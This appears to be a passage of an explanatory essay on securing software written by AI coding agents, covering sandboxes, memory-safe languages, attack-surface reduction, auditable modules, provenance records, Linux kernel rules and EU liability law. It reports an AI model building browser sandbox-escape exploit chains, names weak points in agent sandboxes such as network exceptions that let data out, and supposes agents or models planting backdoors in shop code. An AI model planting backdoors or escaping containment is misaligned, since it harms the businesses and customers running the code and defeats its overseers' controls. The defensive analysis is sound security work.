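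The sandbox is part of the trusted computing base, so a flaw in it can let a program escape. The xv6 theorem shows that sandboxed programs cannot damage the kernel, but ordinary systems have no such proof. Early in 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had written crude exploits for Firefox that worked only in a test version without the browser's sandbox. By October, an unreleased model could get past such defences. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) describes five chains of exploits against browsers and operating systems. According to Root.cz's *Nepublikovaný model Anthropicu sestavil exploity pro Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows i Linux*, the model combined four flaws in the Chrome chain, and opening a web page was enough to start an application outside the browser's sandbox. These were laboratory tests, and the software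 makers have released fixes. A browser's sandbox also has to allow far more than the converter's does, which gives an attacker more to exploit.

### Containing the agent

A firm can sandbox its coding agents too. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, used to rely on users to approve each action. Users approved about 93% of the requests, and Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) says that people paid less attention to each request as they saw more of them. The company then added a sandbox that lets the agent write only in its project folder and blocks the network by default. This cut requests by 84%, according to InfoQ (2026).

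Passwords and keys are safest outside the sandbox. Anthropic, in a passage Willison quotes, points out that credentials that never enter the sandbox can't leak from it, whether the cause is the user, the model or an attacker. Exceptions to the sandbox's network rules are a common weak point. A sandbox that blocks every address except a trusted one still lets data out if strangers can collect files from that address. Willison mentions one such route that Anthropic had missed, through the file service on its own servers.

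Containing the agent protects the developer's computer but does not restrict the code the agent writes, so the finished program needs its own limits. An agent with no network access can still put a backdoor into a shop's order search, which will later run on the shop's server with the server's permissions.

### Languages that prevent memory errors

In ordinary code, memory-safe languages prevent the memory errors that a forgotten check can cause in C and C++. Python and Java check each access while the program runs. Rust also checks list positions this way, and its compiler rejects programs that might use memory after freeing it.

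Google's Android provides the best figures on how much memory-safe languages help. In 2019, memory errors accounted for 76% of Android's vulnerabilities. Google (2024) reported that as developers wrote more new code in these languages, the share fell to 24% in 2024, compared with an industry norm of 70%. The number of memory errors also fell, so the share did not shrink merely because people found more flaws of other kinds. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that the share fell below 20% in 2025.

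Vander Stoep estimates that Android has 0.2 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines of Rust, compared with about 1,000 per million lines of C and C++. The Rust figure is based on a single flaw in about 5 million lines, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.1 per million, still about 900 times lower than for C and C++. However, people have had less time to search the Rust code.

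The one flaw was in an "unsafe" block of CrabbyAVIF, which decodes images. In these blocks, Rust lets programmers do things that the compiler can't check, such as controlling hardware directly. Android surrounds large pieces of memory with guard areas that no program may access, so the error caused a crash instead of silently corrupting data, and Google fixed it before release.

About 4% of Android's Rust code is in unsafe blocks. If the firm with 250,000 new lines a month had the same share, a reviewer looking for memory errors could concentrate on 10,000 lines, which would take 25 hours instead of 625. A web shop would need much less unsafe code than an operating system.

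Writing new code in Rust instead of C++ seems to add little work. Vander Stoep found that Rust changes spent about 25% less time in review than C++ changes, and that developers had to undo medium and large ones about a quarter as often. Moving existing C code to Rust takes more work because somebody has to translate it.

A memory-safe language does not fix the shop's other problems. The injectable query, the excessive refunds and both backdoors are in Python, which is already memory-safe. An attacker may still be able to take a Rust program offline, because the program usually stops when it detects an access outside the permitted memory.

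### Code that strangers can reach

A program's attack surface is the set of parts that an attacker can reach. *Using Claude to reduce the attack surface of code* (Rohlf, October 2026) describes how Anthropic used Claude to look for parts that were exposed to outsiders without good reason. The study covered 25 open-source projects with more than 5 million lines of code and 17,000 settings, according to TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues*.

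Claude identified 493 cases of needless exposure and conflicting settings, which were not necessarily vulnerabilities. All 11 projects meant only for logged-in users had code that anyone could reach without logging in. Help Net Security's *Anthropic finds 94 cases where open-source projects drop security controls without warning* (2026) reports that none of these cases was immediately exploitable by itself.

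The conflicting settings were more alarming. Claude found 162 combinations that the software accepted without any warning or documentation of their combined effect, and 94 of them switched off a security control. For example, an administrator might block connections from `bad.example`. An incoming connection carries only a numeric address, so the server has to look up the name. In four projects, if another setting had turned off these lookups, the server compared `bad.example` with something like `203.0.113.7`, found no match and let the connection in. In another project, a 21-year-old conflict meant that a server that was supposed to demand a certificate from every client could accept anyone.

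The study's main example was OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to remote computers. It contained about 4,500 lines of experimental code for a new type of digital signature. Administrators could exclude this type, but OpenSSH processed a stranger's key before checking whether its type was allowed. The first fix, in version 10.5, moved the check earlier. Claude then found that a client could still get past the check by misstating the key's type or by using a certificate. Version 10.6 put the checks inside the code that reads the key. As a result, strangers can reach about a fifth less OpenSSH code before logging in.

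Claude Code had a similar fault. InfoQ reports that the tool processed a project's settings file before the user had agreed to trust the project, and that the file could contain a command to run at startup.

If unknown flaws were spread evenly through OpenSSH's reachable code, the change would have put about a fifth of them out of strangers' reach without anybody having to find them. Experimental code is probably more flawed than the rest, so the benefit may be larger. *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the security researcher Halvar Flake, who called attack-surface reduction "the one thing that reliably works". But it can't help with code that strangers have to reach. Customers must be able to use the order search, so a flaw or backdoor there stays exposed. Removing a feature can also disrupt the work of people who rely on it, so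 Anthropic's tool leaves potentially disruptive changes for a person to review.

### Small parts that people can read

The shop could also insist that agents write the critical parts in a form that people can audit, with small modules, plain code and few connections to the rest of the program. Payments are an obvious candidate:

```python
def pay_refund(order, amount):
    if not 0 < amount <= order.paid - order.refunded:
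        raise ValueError("refund not allowed")
    order.refunded += amount
    bank.send(order.customer, amount)
```

Agents can write all the code that decides how large a refund should be, as long as only these five lines can pay it. These lines stop both the backdoor that pays double and the refund for five items on an order of two, even if nobody knows about either flaw. They would not stop a backdoor that refunds the whole order when a customer returns one item.

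The payment code has to run as a separate program that alone holds the bank password. If it shares a Python program with the other code, any function in that program can read the password and send money itself, even if the source is divided into modules. The payment code also has to get the amount the customer paid from records that the other code can't alter.

This approach has drawbacks. Somebody has to decide where the boundaries go, and each separate program is one more thing to run and maintain. Messages between programs are slower than calls within one, and plain code is sometimes slower than heavily optimised code. Reviewers also have to reject working code that is too complicated, although an agent can rewrite it quickly.

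If 5% of the firm's 250,000 monthly lines were critical, one person could read them in about 31 hours, as long as a random 5% sample would take. Reading the critical lines does more to prevent serious harm, but a random sample gives a better estimate of the total number of flaws. The firm may also misjudge which lines are critical, which would be an easy mistake to make with a feature like OpenClaw's check of display names.

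### What a signature shows

A company can sign the software it releases. The customer's computer checks the signature before installing the file, and the check fails if somebody has altered the file on the way. The company can also sign a record of which source code and build system produced the binary, and reproducible builds let outsiders test whether that record is true.

A valid signature shows where software came from but doesn't show that it is safe. Jia Tan signed the backdoored xz releases with genuine signatures. Stolen accounts cause the same problem. The Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* mentions Shai-Hulud and Miasma, two outbreaks of malicious packages that copied themselves through public registries. Shai-Hulud stole developers' credentials and used them to publish infected versions of those developers' packages.

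A software bill of materials lists the packages in a program and their versions. When a flaw is announced in a package such as wolfSSL, a company with these lists can quickly find every program that needs the update. The lists don't identify unannounced flaws, and they don't cover code that an agent writes from scratch, even if it writes the same flawed line at many companies.

A third kind of record shows which tool wrote which code. From early 2026 the Linux kernel's developers asked contributors to mark AI-assisted changes with an "Assisted-by" tag, but in October the maintainers agreed to drop it. In the development cycle for version 7.3, only 1,884 of 18,533 changes carried the tag, although one maintainer guessed that about 90% of contributors used language models. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* reports that some contributors had never read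 the rule and others feared a backlash.

By then the tag had lost much of its value for security. In July, a patch by Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants* had replaced the model's name with the word "LLM", on the grounds that the name was free advertising and gave developers little information. But if researchers discover that a particular model plants backdoors, its users will need to find everything it wrote. A firm can keep better records than the kernel project because it runs its own agents and can log the model's version automatically instead of relying on contributors to mention it.

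### Project rules and official advice

The Linux kernel's rules still make a person responsible for every change. The kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents from adding the "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies that the contributor has the right to submit the code. The person who submits the change must review all the AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it. *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, also in the kernel documentation, adds that contributors should disclose the tools they used and, where practical, the prompts. Contributors must also understand and be able to defend everything they submit. If they can't, maintainers may reject the change without detailed review.

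Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, opposes rules about which tools people may use but expects them to understand their code. Laurent Pinchart, another kernel developer, wanted to keep a disclosure requirement, and argued that a rule shows people what the project expects even if some cheat. Among other projects, NetBSD has banned AI-generated code, and the graphics project Mesa requires contributors to understand any they submit, according to Hackaday's *New Linux Kernel Rules Put The Onus On Humans* (2026).

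A maintainer can test a contributor's understanding by asking questions, but the contributor can pass the questions to an agent. Old code written by humans can be hard to understand too. Torvalds used a language model to make sense of a reported bug in kernel code that was too obscure to follow. Testing confirmed the bug and found three more, all dating from 2013.

National agencies have mostly issued advice. In March 2026 the UK's NCSC called vibe coding an "intolerable risk" for many organisations at present, but also saw in it "glimpses of a new paradigm", Computer Weekly reports. In vibe coding, people have AI write software from plain-language requests and often don't read the result. The NCSC's head, Richard Horne, said that software written by well-trained tools could be more secure than today's, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *RSA Conference*. In 2024 the German and French agencies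 jointly recommended that firms expand their quality checks in step with the productivity they gain from AI coding tools.

NCSC research supports Horne's dissatisfaction with human programming. It found that the number of defects per line has barely changed, while the amount of code in systems doubles every 42 months, according to ITPro's *NCSC warns vibe coding poses a major risk to businesses*. To keep the total number of defects steady, programmers would have had to halve their defect rate each time the amount of code doubled.

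### Who answers for the flaw

Lawfare warns that the weak quality control of vibe coding may also create legal risks. The European Union's main law on the security of software products is the Cyber Resilience Act, which came into force on 10 December 2024 and whose requirements apply in stages. It covers software and connected devices that companies supply commercially in the EU. It would mostly not cover the shop's own website, but it could cover a phone app that the shop distributes.

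Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to give the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. Most other duties begin on 11 December 2027, when manufacturers will have to release products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, limit their products' attack surface and keep a list of at least the main components. They must also check that third-party components don't compromise security, and normally provide security updates for at least five years. Fines for breaching the main requirements can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

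The Act puts these duties on the company that markets the product under its own name, whoever or whatever wrote the code. A manufacturer can therefore release code that no person has read if the product meets the requirements, whereas the kernel's rules require somebody to review it. Volunteers who publish free software outside any business are not manufacturers under the Act, but a company that builds their code into a commercial product takes on the duties for that product.

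If the order search leaks customers' data, the shop is accountable under the EU's data protection law, which requires appropriate security and makes no exception for code written by an agent. A new EU directive covers some other kinds of harm, such as injuries and damaged property, and treats software as a product. People harmed will have to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026.

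A company that has paid for such damage might try to recover the money from the supplier of the AI model, but the contract may make the customer responsible for checking the code. A person who planted the flaw can also be prosecuted. If a model planted it, the duties stay with the companies that supplied the model and released its code, because a model can't be prosecuted.
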